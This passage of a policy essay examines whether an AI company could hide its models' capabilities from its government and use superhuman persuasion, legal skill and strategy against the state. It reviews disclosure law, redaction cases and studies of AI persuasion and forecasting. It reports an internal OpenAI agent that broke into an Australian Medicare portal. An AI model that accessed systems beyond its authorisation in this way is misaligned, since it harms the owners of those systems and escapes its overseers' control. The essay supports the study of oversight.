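In March 2025, the best models had a METR time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now, twenty months later, reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A government whose supplier was thirty months of progress behind would be worse off than one relying today on models from March 2025. If its supplier were only six months behind, officials could probably still check the leader's claims and find many of the same software flaws.

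The government could also buy from the leading company, which has a strong reason to sell because it needs revenue to pay for chips. A company that withheld its best model would give up that income and might lose customers to a rival. It would withhold the model only if it expected to gain more from using it alone, for example by putting all its compute into research. Cotra takes this possibility seriously and proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

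### From AI research to law and politics

A lab could be far ahead in AI research without being much better at anything that helps it against a government. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with a legal strategy that may take years to succeed or fail.

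METR's recent tests show this unevenness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam adds that between June and October, the length of task AI could handle in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

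Models' weakness on hard-to-score tasks may not last. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on these tasks too, and a lab with very fast research could focus it on whatever its models do badly. Forethought thinks that automating AI research could make many dangerous capabilities appear at around the same time.

Success is also easy to check for some of those capabilities. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, so hacking suits reinforcement learning about as well as mathematics does. A lab might therefore have a large lead in attacking computer networks well before its models gave better legal or political advice than a rival's.

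## Whether a company could hide its AI's capabilities from the state

If officials knew that a lab had an AI able to break into most computer networks, they could demand access to it, post guards at its data centers or order the company to switch it off. Such a capability is therefore far more useful to a company if its government doesn't know about it. Companies can keep a government uninformed in several ways, and the law treats these methods very differently.

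### Silence, redaction, understatement and falsehood

The simplest way for a company to hide a capability is to say nothing about it, which is usually lawful. American companies have no general duty to tell the government what they have invented, and trade secret law helps them protect it. They have to disclose it only if something specific requires them to, such as a statute, a contract or a subpoena. Federal law makes it a crime to hide a material fact from an agency by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts have generally applied this only where the company already had a duty to disclose the fact.

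Unlike silence, redaction lets officials see that something is missing and ask for it. A company may redact a voluntary publication as heavily as it likes, but it needs a legal ground to withhold any part of a document that a court has demanded. Commercial secrecy alone is rarely enough, since a judge can order the company to hand over its trade secrets on confidential terms.

US law is uneven about understatements, which are literally true but leave a false impression. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that shareholders can use the main antifraud rule to sue a company over a half-truth, but not over pure silence. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), however, it held that a literally true answer under oath is not perjury, even if the witness meant to mislead. Officials therefore have to ask precise questions, which is hard when they don't know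 what the company has built.

Lying carries the greatest legal risk. Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, even if they were not under oath.

A company may have good reasons for secrecy unrelated to the government. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay, METR calls on labs to disclose the dangerous capabilities of unreleased models. METR also accepts that transparency can conflict with security, and that secrecy gives a model some protection. But a lab that hides a model from thieves and rivals also hides it from officials, unless it tells them separately.

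### How power could build up unseen

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, described how a company could gain power just by keeping quiet about its AI. Once a model can do the job of AI researchers, a lab might go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, and using the model could be worth much more to the lab than the income from selling it. Apollo therefore expected labs to keep more of their best systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

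Outsiders learn what an AI can do mostly by using it, so if a company kept its newest systems in-house, outsiders would know less and less about them as its research sped up. Apollo's worst case is an "intelligence explosion" inside a single company, in which AI improves AI ever faster. The company could accumulate power undetected, and this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. Apollo wanted labs to describe each advanced system to selected government agencies before the labs' own staff began using it, perhaps in return for energy and better security.

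Apollo conceded that there was little public evidence of how labs use their models internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and held back Voice Engine, which imitates people's voices, for more than a year. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Labs can evidently keep a strong model for months without the public noticing. But Apollo attributed the Voice Engine delay to caution, and nothing suggests that either company used the time to gain an advantage over a government.

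### The unreleased models of late 2026

There is now better evidence that labs hold much stronger models than they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Some people at the companies have discussed whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. The stated reason is that the models are hard to control, but outsiders would also know less about them, as Apollo feared.

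The sources are anonymous, but the companies' own data support part of the account. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, on a composite measure of capability.

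Anthropic therefore revealed the existence of its newest model within about a month. It would be much harder to tell from the charts whether that model is dangerously good at, say, hacking or persuasion. A composite score averages over many skills, and pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns in reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out.

Labs also like to publicize what their systems can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Any government that followed the news would have known from this alone that Anthropic had an extraordinarily capable system.

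### What Anthropic left out

METR's assessment of Anthropic is an unusually well-documented case of redaction. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal" (METR's assessment, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa 2026).

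Outside reviews are not always heavily redacted. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and withheld nothing important to its conclusions except what the report marks. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, but did neither. Both reviews concerned misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The heavy redactions came when the subject was the speed of research. Rivals would want that information most, but a government would need it to judge whether one lab was getting far ahead of the others.

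Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has public and private versions, is a milder case of understatement. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup of more than twofold was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

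The difference matters only because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned this on November 5, almost four months later. But METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shown it the private one, which a company intent on deceiving people would be unlikely to do.

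Anthropic also had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models and published the criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

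### The request from the British parliament

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) says the company had one week to supply it or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

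In a letter sent the same day, Byrne (2026) replied that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. This is a strong reply, because a rival gains nothing from a document the committee keeps to itself. Anthropic could still argue that committees leak, but White's letter does not include that argument.

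A Commons committee can formally demand papers, but Parliament has little practical power to punish anyone who refuses, least of all a foreign company such as Anthropic. Anthropic had also declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute in September. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that this raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. A company can keep information from an allied government while its own government has it, or could get it. The letters are evidence of how little a foreign parliament can learn, but they don't show that Anthropic kept anything from American officials.

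### The months before Australia knew

Australia also had to wait for information from an American company. In the early hours of June 19, 2026, local time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

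OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, twelve weeks after the breach. For almost eight of those weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review that covered billions of agent runs, but Australia did not know about it for another four weeks.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access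 and its response (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026).

The government then caused further delays. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and they opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard of the breach nine days after the email.

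OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the events in the timeline could have happened without a plan to deceive Australia. That makes the case more worrying in one respect, because even an honest company has to notice an incident before it can report it, so a government that relies on the company's reports will learn of incidents late.

### Volkswagen

The German carmaker Volkswagen lied to regulators for years. In 2006 its engineers began designing software that made diesel cars run cleaner in official tests than on the road. The first of these cars went on sale in the United States in 2008, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exposed the deception on September 18, 2015. By then Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

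The first evidence against Volkswagen came from outside the government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on real roads. They found that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. After they published their results in May 2014, the company blamed technical faults and offered a recall. The EPA and California's air regulator kept testing and refused to approve the 2016 models until Volkswagen could explain the results. The company confessed to the regulators in September 2015. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid a $2.8 billion penalty.

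The Volkswagen case shows that a large company can keep up a falsehood for about seven years, even with regulators whose job is to check. In one way an AI lab would find this easier. Researchers in West Virginia could test a Volkswagen because it was on sale, but outsiders can't buy access to a model that a lab keeps in-house. Regulators could force Volkswagen to confess because it needed their approval to sell its next cars, but a lab needs no certificate to use a model internally.

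In another way, a lab would find it harder than Volkswagen did to keep its secret. Volkswagen hid software that took up no room and used no power. A frontier lab needs enormous buildings, and many of its employees use the system it would have to hide.

### What gives a program away

A large data center needs building permits, a connection to the electricity grid and a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses permits and satellite images to estimate the capacity of the largest ones. Officials can also ask the few companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing capacity who their customers are. A lab therefore has little chance of hiding roughly how much compute it has.

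The lab's use of that compute is far less visible. The lab can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to run automated research, and the building looks the same from outside either way. A better algorithm can also make the lab's AI more capable without any additional chips.

Staff know much more. The Axios report depended on people who were worried enough to talk, and more than 1,300 lab employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development. Companies can discourage employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to take away their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. A lab could also restrict its best model to a few executives and engineers, and it would have fewer potential whistleblowers as AI took over more of the work.

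American law restricts spying on American companies, which makes it harder for intelligence services to discover capabilities that an AI company is hiding. To wiretap a company for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to persuade a court that there is probable cause to consider it an agent of a foreign power. The FBI can get a search warrant if it suspects a crime, but it isn't a crime for a company to withhold information it has no legal duty to disclose. These rules don't bind foreign intelligence services, so a rival state could conceivably learn about a model before the host government does. Chinese labs have less legal protection from their own government, because a 2017 law obliges Chinese organizations to assist the state's intelligence work.

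A lab's products show the minimum its AI can do. If customers can buy a model that finds flaws in software, the lab has one at least as good. The state can't tell from the products how much better the lab's best model is, and the gap widens if the lab sells less of its best work.

Investors give companies a reason to disclose their AI's capabilities, because they pay more for shares in a company whose AI is impressive. Anthropic's remark about its acceleration threshold, for example, came in the filing for its stock market listing. A company that boasted about its AI to shareholders but told regulators that it barely helped would be creating evidence against itself. This does not apply to a lab owned by a few people who agree to keep quiet.

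Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with access to its staff and records, can see the most. According to Brinsa, METR's team obtained benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Satellites could not provide this information. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research done by AI.

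Outside evaluators are limited because they need the company's invitation. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and it decided which of METR's evidence the public would see. If evaluators find something alarming that they may not publish, the finding helps the government only if their agreement lets them tell officials. They also can't assess a model they don't know about. Still, they can get a company to correct itself. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

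### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws that explicitly mention internal use. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a "frontier model", which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

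The law prohibits some silence that would otherwise be legal. It also prohibits some understatement, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier lab.

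The bigger limitation is that SB 53 covers only some kinds of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control. Giving a model's owner superhuman legal and political advice is not on the list. The company also writes its own assessment and sends it to a California agency rather than to the federal government, although the agency may pass on reports of safety incidents.

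California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is closely modeled on SB 53 but allows only 72 hours. Either deadline would be much shorter than the four weeks that Australia waited after OpenAI had documented the breach. But California's definition of an incident depends largely on injury, death or a model deceiving its own developer, so a break-in like the Medicare one might not qualify. SB 53's special whistleblower protections are for employees who work on the risk of such incidents, so a company lawyer who discovered a secret plan would have to rely on other laws.

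The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of the Californian figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. However, these duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that a model used only for research fits that description, but the Commission could reply that the research is essential to the lab's products.

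### Why compute thresholds catch less than they used to

Lawmakers chose operations as a threshold because officials can estimate them before anyone has tested a model. The total is the number of chips in use multiplied by their speed and running time. The Nvidia chips that labs bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024 can each realistically perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Few companies can do that, and they can't easily hide the equipment.

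The threshold works only if dangerous models need that much compute. On December 4, alongside Kaplan's essay, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the further statement that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Most of these models would therefore not count as frontier models in California, although they were among the most capable in the world.

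Better algorithms make this possible. Suppose that each year researchers can get the same performance from a third of the compute. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would then need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, or some 3,200 of the same chips for 100 days. A large lab could run that on a small part of one data center, and a much smaller company could afford it too. backslashN considers this very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips.

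The word "most" matters because Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. If so, Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer, and SB 53 covers at least those models. The European threshold would also cover any model between 10^25 and 10^26. Thresholds therefore still identify the biggest companies. But they are becoming a poor guide to which of a company's models officials should worry about, because a lab's use of compute reveals less about its models' capabilities as its secret algorithms improve.

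### What can stay hidden, from whom and for how long

A lab can't hide its buildings, and it could probably hide the existence of a much stronger model for only a few months, because too many employees would be using it. The model's specific abilities are easier to keep secret. The public, rivals and foreign parliaments may not learn about them until the lab has moved on to the next model, when the information is of little use.

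The host government is in a much better position to find out what a lab's AI can do, but only if it asks. American officials can use subpoenas and court orders, and a lab that receives one has to tell the truth, fight in court or commit a crime. Some companies will choose the crime, as Volkswagen did when it deceived regulators about its cars' emissions for seven years. A lab's deception would probably not last as long, because AI lab staff have been more willing to talk and the lab would have to keep explaining equipment that everyone can see.

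The concealment might not have to last long. If research ran at ten times the ordinary pace, the twelve weeks between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email would bring more than two years of ordinary progress. A few months of lawful silence would give a company a modest head start on its government at the current pace, but at a much faster pace it could hide an exclusive lead until the company had used it.

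## What superhuman strategy, legal skill and persuasion could achieve

A company with a hidden lead would still have to use it to achieve outcomes that its government would have blocked. Better advice, which the case for the company relies on, helps only if the company can act on it with the money, votes or legal rights it has, and other people will respond to what it does. If all the company's options are bad, even perfect advice will help it little.

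This advice draws on three abilities. Strategy means choosing actions that lead to a goal when the outcome is uncertain and other people are making choices too. Legal skill means finding the law that applies to a situation, working out what it permits and building the argument a court is most likely to accept. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them. An AI is superhuman at one of these if it beats the best people at it.

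Persuasion is the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one and compare how far their views move. Experts can grade legal work without knowing who produced it. Strategy is much harder to measure because nobody can rerun a political crisis with a different adviser. Researchers instead test parts of it, such as forecasting and games.

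### Persuasion

Two large studies in 2025 found that a conversation with a chatbot can shift political views. Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford led the larger one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. About 77,000 people in Britain held roughly 91,000 conversations with 19 models, according to Particle.news' *Peer-Reviewed Studies Find AI Chatbots Sway Voters More Than Campaign Ads*. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, though many of these were false. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. A lab can give its own models such training at any time.

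*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a real campaign.

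Neither study tested AI against skilled human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found chatbots more persuasive than human advocates on immigration (0.203 versus 0.135 scale points), but the humans appeared in videos of 30 to 60 seconds and could not reply to viewers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a much fairer comparison, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much further each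 group moved people's ratings than a neutral chat did.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. The AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

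AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior. When Hackenburg and colleagues let people give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A company that wanted to swing a vote this way would have to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

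It would also have to get people talking about the right subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, these would be shifts of one and 21 percentage points, respectively.

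Part of the reason is that 40% of the people in the stealth group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to steer conversations toward it. A passing remark is also much less persuasive than an argument. If the instruction had no effect on the people who never saw the topic mentioned, the average effect on the rest was still only about 0.06 standard deviations.

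These results suggest that it would be harder for a lab to steer voters secretly through its own chatbot. Cruder attempts are easy to notice. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the public soon found out.

A company may need to persuade only a few dozen officials, though, who might willingly spend hours discussing AI policy. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. But the participants were strangers with nothing at stake. An official has a party, a staff and opponents who will point out flaws in the argument, and none of these experiments tested people in those circumstances.

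### Legal skill

The comparison most favorable to AI is Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). Sixteen law professors wrote 40 questions that contract law students might ask, answered them, and then compared anonymous answers from colleagues and AI. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to students, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. However, explaining contract law to a student is very different from litigation, where an opponent attacks every weak point.

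AI has also done well against practicing lawyers. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Scott, 2025) describes a 2025 test in which the company Vals AI gave lawyers and four AI tools the same 200 research questions. The AI tools were more accurate overall. The lawyers did better on questions that required more nuance, including complex ones that spanned several jurisdictions, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2025).

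Vals AI's next test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter standard. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions, and 13 models released between February and June 2026 answered them using search tools. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion the attorneys had set and every citation was genuine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85% of the available marks but got only 42.9% of the questions fully right. The models did worst when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities, and those that searched more or cost more were not reliably more accurate.

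If a legal plan depended on five separate points of law, and a model had a 42.9% chance of getting each one fully right, it would get all five right only about 1.5% of the time. Lawyers did not take this test, so we don't know whether they would have done better. Still, the result suggests that a company would be foolish to stake its future on unchecked legal advice.

Newer models still tend to miss parts of legal tasks. On a November 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 satisfied 94.4% of the criteria for tasks such as reviewing the contracts in a company takeover, but fully passed only 20.8% of the tasks. Running the model cost $7.33 per task, so a company could run the same task a hundred times for $733 and pay a good lawyer to find the remaining mistakes.

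The economist David Autor and researchers at Google tested this kind of cooperation in a field experiment, randomly assigning 133 patent attorneys from 11 American firms to work with or without AI for three months. Graders assessed the drafts without knowing which group had produced them, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that after 90 days the drafts written with AI were 0.38 standard deviations better. That would lift an average draft to about the 65th percentile. Google provided the tools and paid for the study.

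AI's effect on the cost of legal work may matter more than its effect on the quality. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an AI law firm won a case for a client who paid less than $1,000, and that no lawyer had overseen the work before trial. A frontier lab can already afford excellent lawyers, so it gains less from cheap legal work than a small business does. It gains mainly from work that would otherwise be too expensive even for a large company, such as checking every regulation in every state for a favorable exception. The government can still respond by changing the law.

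### Strategy

Forecasting is the best-measured part of strategy. Forecasters assign probabilities to future events and score better the closer those probabilities are to the outcomes. The natural human benchmark is "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, or very nearly. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions each season. Its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 the professionals' lead was only 0.26 points, which is well within chance (Wilson (2026),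 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though the four best individual forecasters were still human.

The ForecastBench result is the weaker of the two because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems are still being compared with this fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in whether AI beats them, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same problem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) is by a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. He thought a year earlier that AI couldn't compete, and now considers it close to the best human forecasters.

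For some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026) points out that by August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price. Officials can look up the price too, so a forecaster that merely matches it gives a company no advantage over the government.

Some companies say they do better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but many people are trying the same thing, and those who lose money have less reason to talk about it.

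A strategist also has to change events, not just predict them. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make alliances and often betray each other. Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games against people in 2022. It scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. That was impressive for its time, but Diplomacy has fixed rules and a clear way to win. A government can change the rules during the contest, and its officials may not know what they want until they see the alternatives.

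AI has beaten expert persuaders in text conversations and matched expert forecasters, but nobody has shown that it can plan a long political campaign better than an experienced politician. This evidence fits Davidson's expectation that AI would become good at persuasion before strategic planning.

### Missing information and luck

Much of what decides a political contest is never written down. However intelligent an AI is, it can't deduce from public documents what a minister privately promised a colleague. But a company knows more than anyone else about its own models, and its AI could read every speech, contract and court filing that bears on a dispute, which no human staff could do. The company's information advantage should therefore be greatest on questions about the technology and smallest in predicting what officials will do next.

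Luck also limits what good advice can achieve, though less so if the company has many chances. Suppose better advice raises a company's chance of winning a dispute with its government from 50% to 60%. The company would still have a 40% chance of losing any one dispute, but over 25 independent disputes of equal importance, it would win a majority about 85% of the time. A company with a modest advantage should therefore prefer many small contests to one decisive one. The government should prefer a single decisive contest, and it can often force one by passing a law that settles all the disputes at once.

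### A thousand lawyer-years a day

Courts, legislatures and agencies work at human speed, however fast a company's AI is. Even if the AI did a thousand lawyer-years of work every day, a court with one judge would still hear one case at a time.

If a lawyer works 2,000 hours a year, the company gets two million hours of legal work a day. At one finished page per hour, that is two million pages. A judge reading 30 pages an hour, eight hours a day, would need more than 33 years of working days to read them. But courts limit the length of filings, so the company would lose almost all of its advantage in volume there. American federal appeals courts generally limit a main brief to 13,000 words, which this judge could read in under two hours.

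The company can instead use its AI's labor to improve the one brief it files. If a brief takes 200 hours of work, the AI can write 10,000 versions in a day and pick the best. If the quality of the versions follows a bell curve, the best will be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. A government with a hundredth of the capacity could write 100 versions, and its best would be about 2.5 above, so the company's hundredfold advantage in labor would improve its brief by less than 1.5 standard deviations.

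This also assumes that each side can tell which version is best. If each side's ratings correlate at only 0.5 with what the judge finds convincing, the expected gains halve, to about 1.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. A brilliant brief may still lose if the law is clearly on the other side.

The company keeps more of its advantage in work that the judge never sees. It can prepare an answer to every argument the government might make, work out which disputes to settle, and search for a lawful way to get what it wants without going to court. It can also overload the government's lawyers, who have to read whatever the rules allow the company to send them. Ten lawyers reading at the judge's speed would get through 2,400 pages a day.

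The company could also use the court's slowness. If each case takes two weeks, the court can hear about 25 a year, so filing 50 cases would create a two-year queue. The delay helps the company if it is allowed to keep running its AI until the judge rules, but hurts it if the government has already shut the AI down. Judges can also counter this tactic by combining similar cases, throwing out hopeless ones quickly, issuing emergency orders and punishing lawyers who abuse the process.

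### Distrust of AI, and officials with AI of their own

Officials may be suspicious of arguments that they know came from a company's AI. Lawyers already have a reason to be wary of polished writing. Drawing on experience as a managing attorney at a California court, Mixon (2026) argues in *The brief on my desk is good* that polished writing used to show that someone had thought hard about a case, but because of AI it no longer does.

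There is little evidence so far that this suspicion protects people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In their own experiments, people mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false. A company can also avoid suspicion by having a human lobbyist or lawyer present what the AI wrote. Officials with staff who check claims are better protected than survey participants, but an AI can produce claims much faster than people can check them.

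Officials could do the checking with a comparable model from a rival lab, but only if they are in the habit of using AI. Of the 112 American federal judges who responded to a random-sample survey in late 2025, 61.6% had used AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it weekly or daily, according to Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*. The sample included 502 judges, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

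A company also keeps some power when both sides of a contest have equal access to its models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it could decide which positions the models will argue for, and so favor one side.

Officials who rely on AI may also be worse off than they expect if they lose it. At the end of the patent experiment, all the attorneys reviewed a patent without AI. Senior attorneys who had spent three months working with it did better than their peers, by 0.45 standard deviations, but junior attorneys did no better on average. Only 24 junior attorneys took this test, so the result is tentative. If it holds for government lawyers, an agency that gives its junior staff AI will get better work from them right away, but those staff will be no better at working without it if the supplier cuts off access.

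## Lobbying, litigation and regulatory capture

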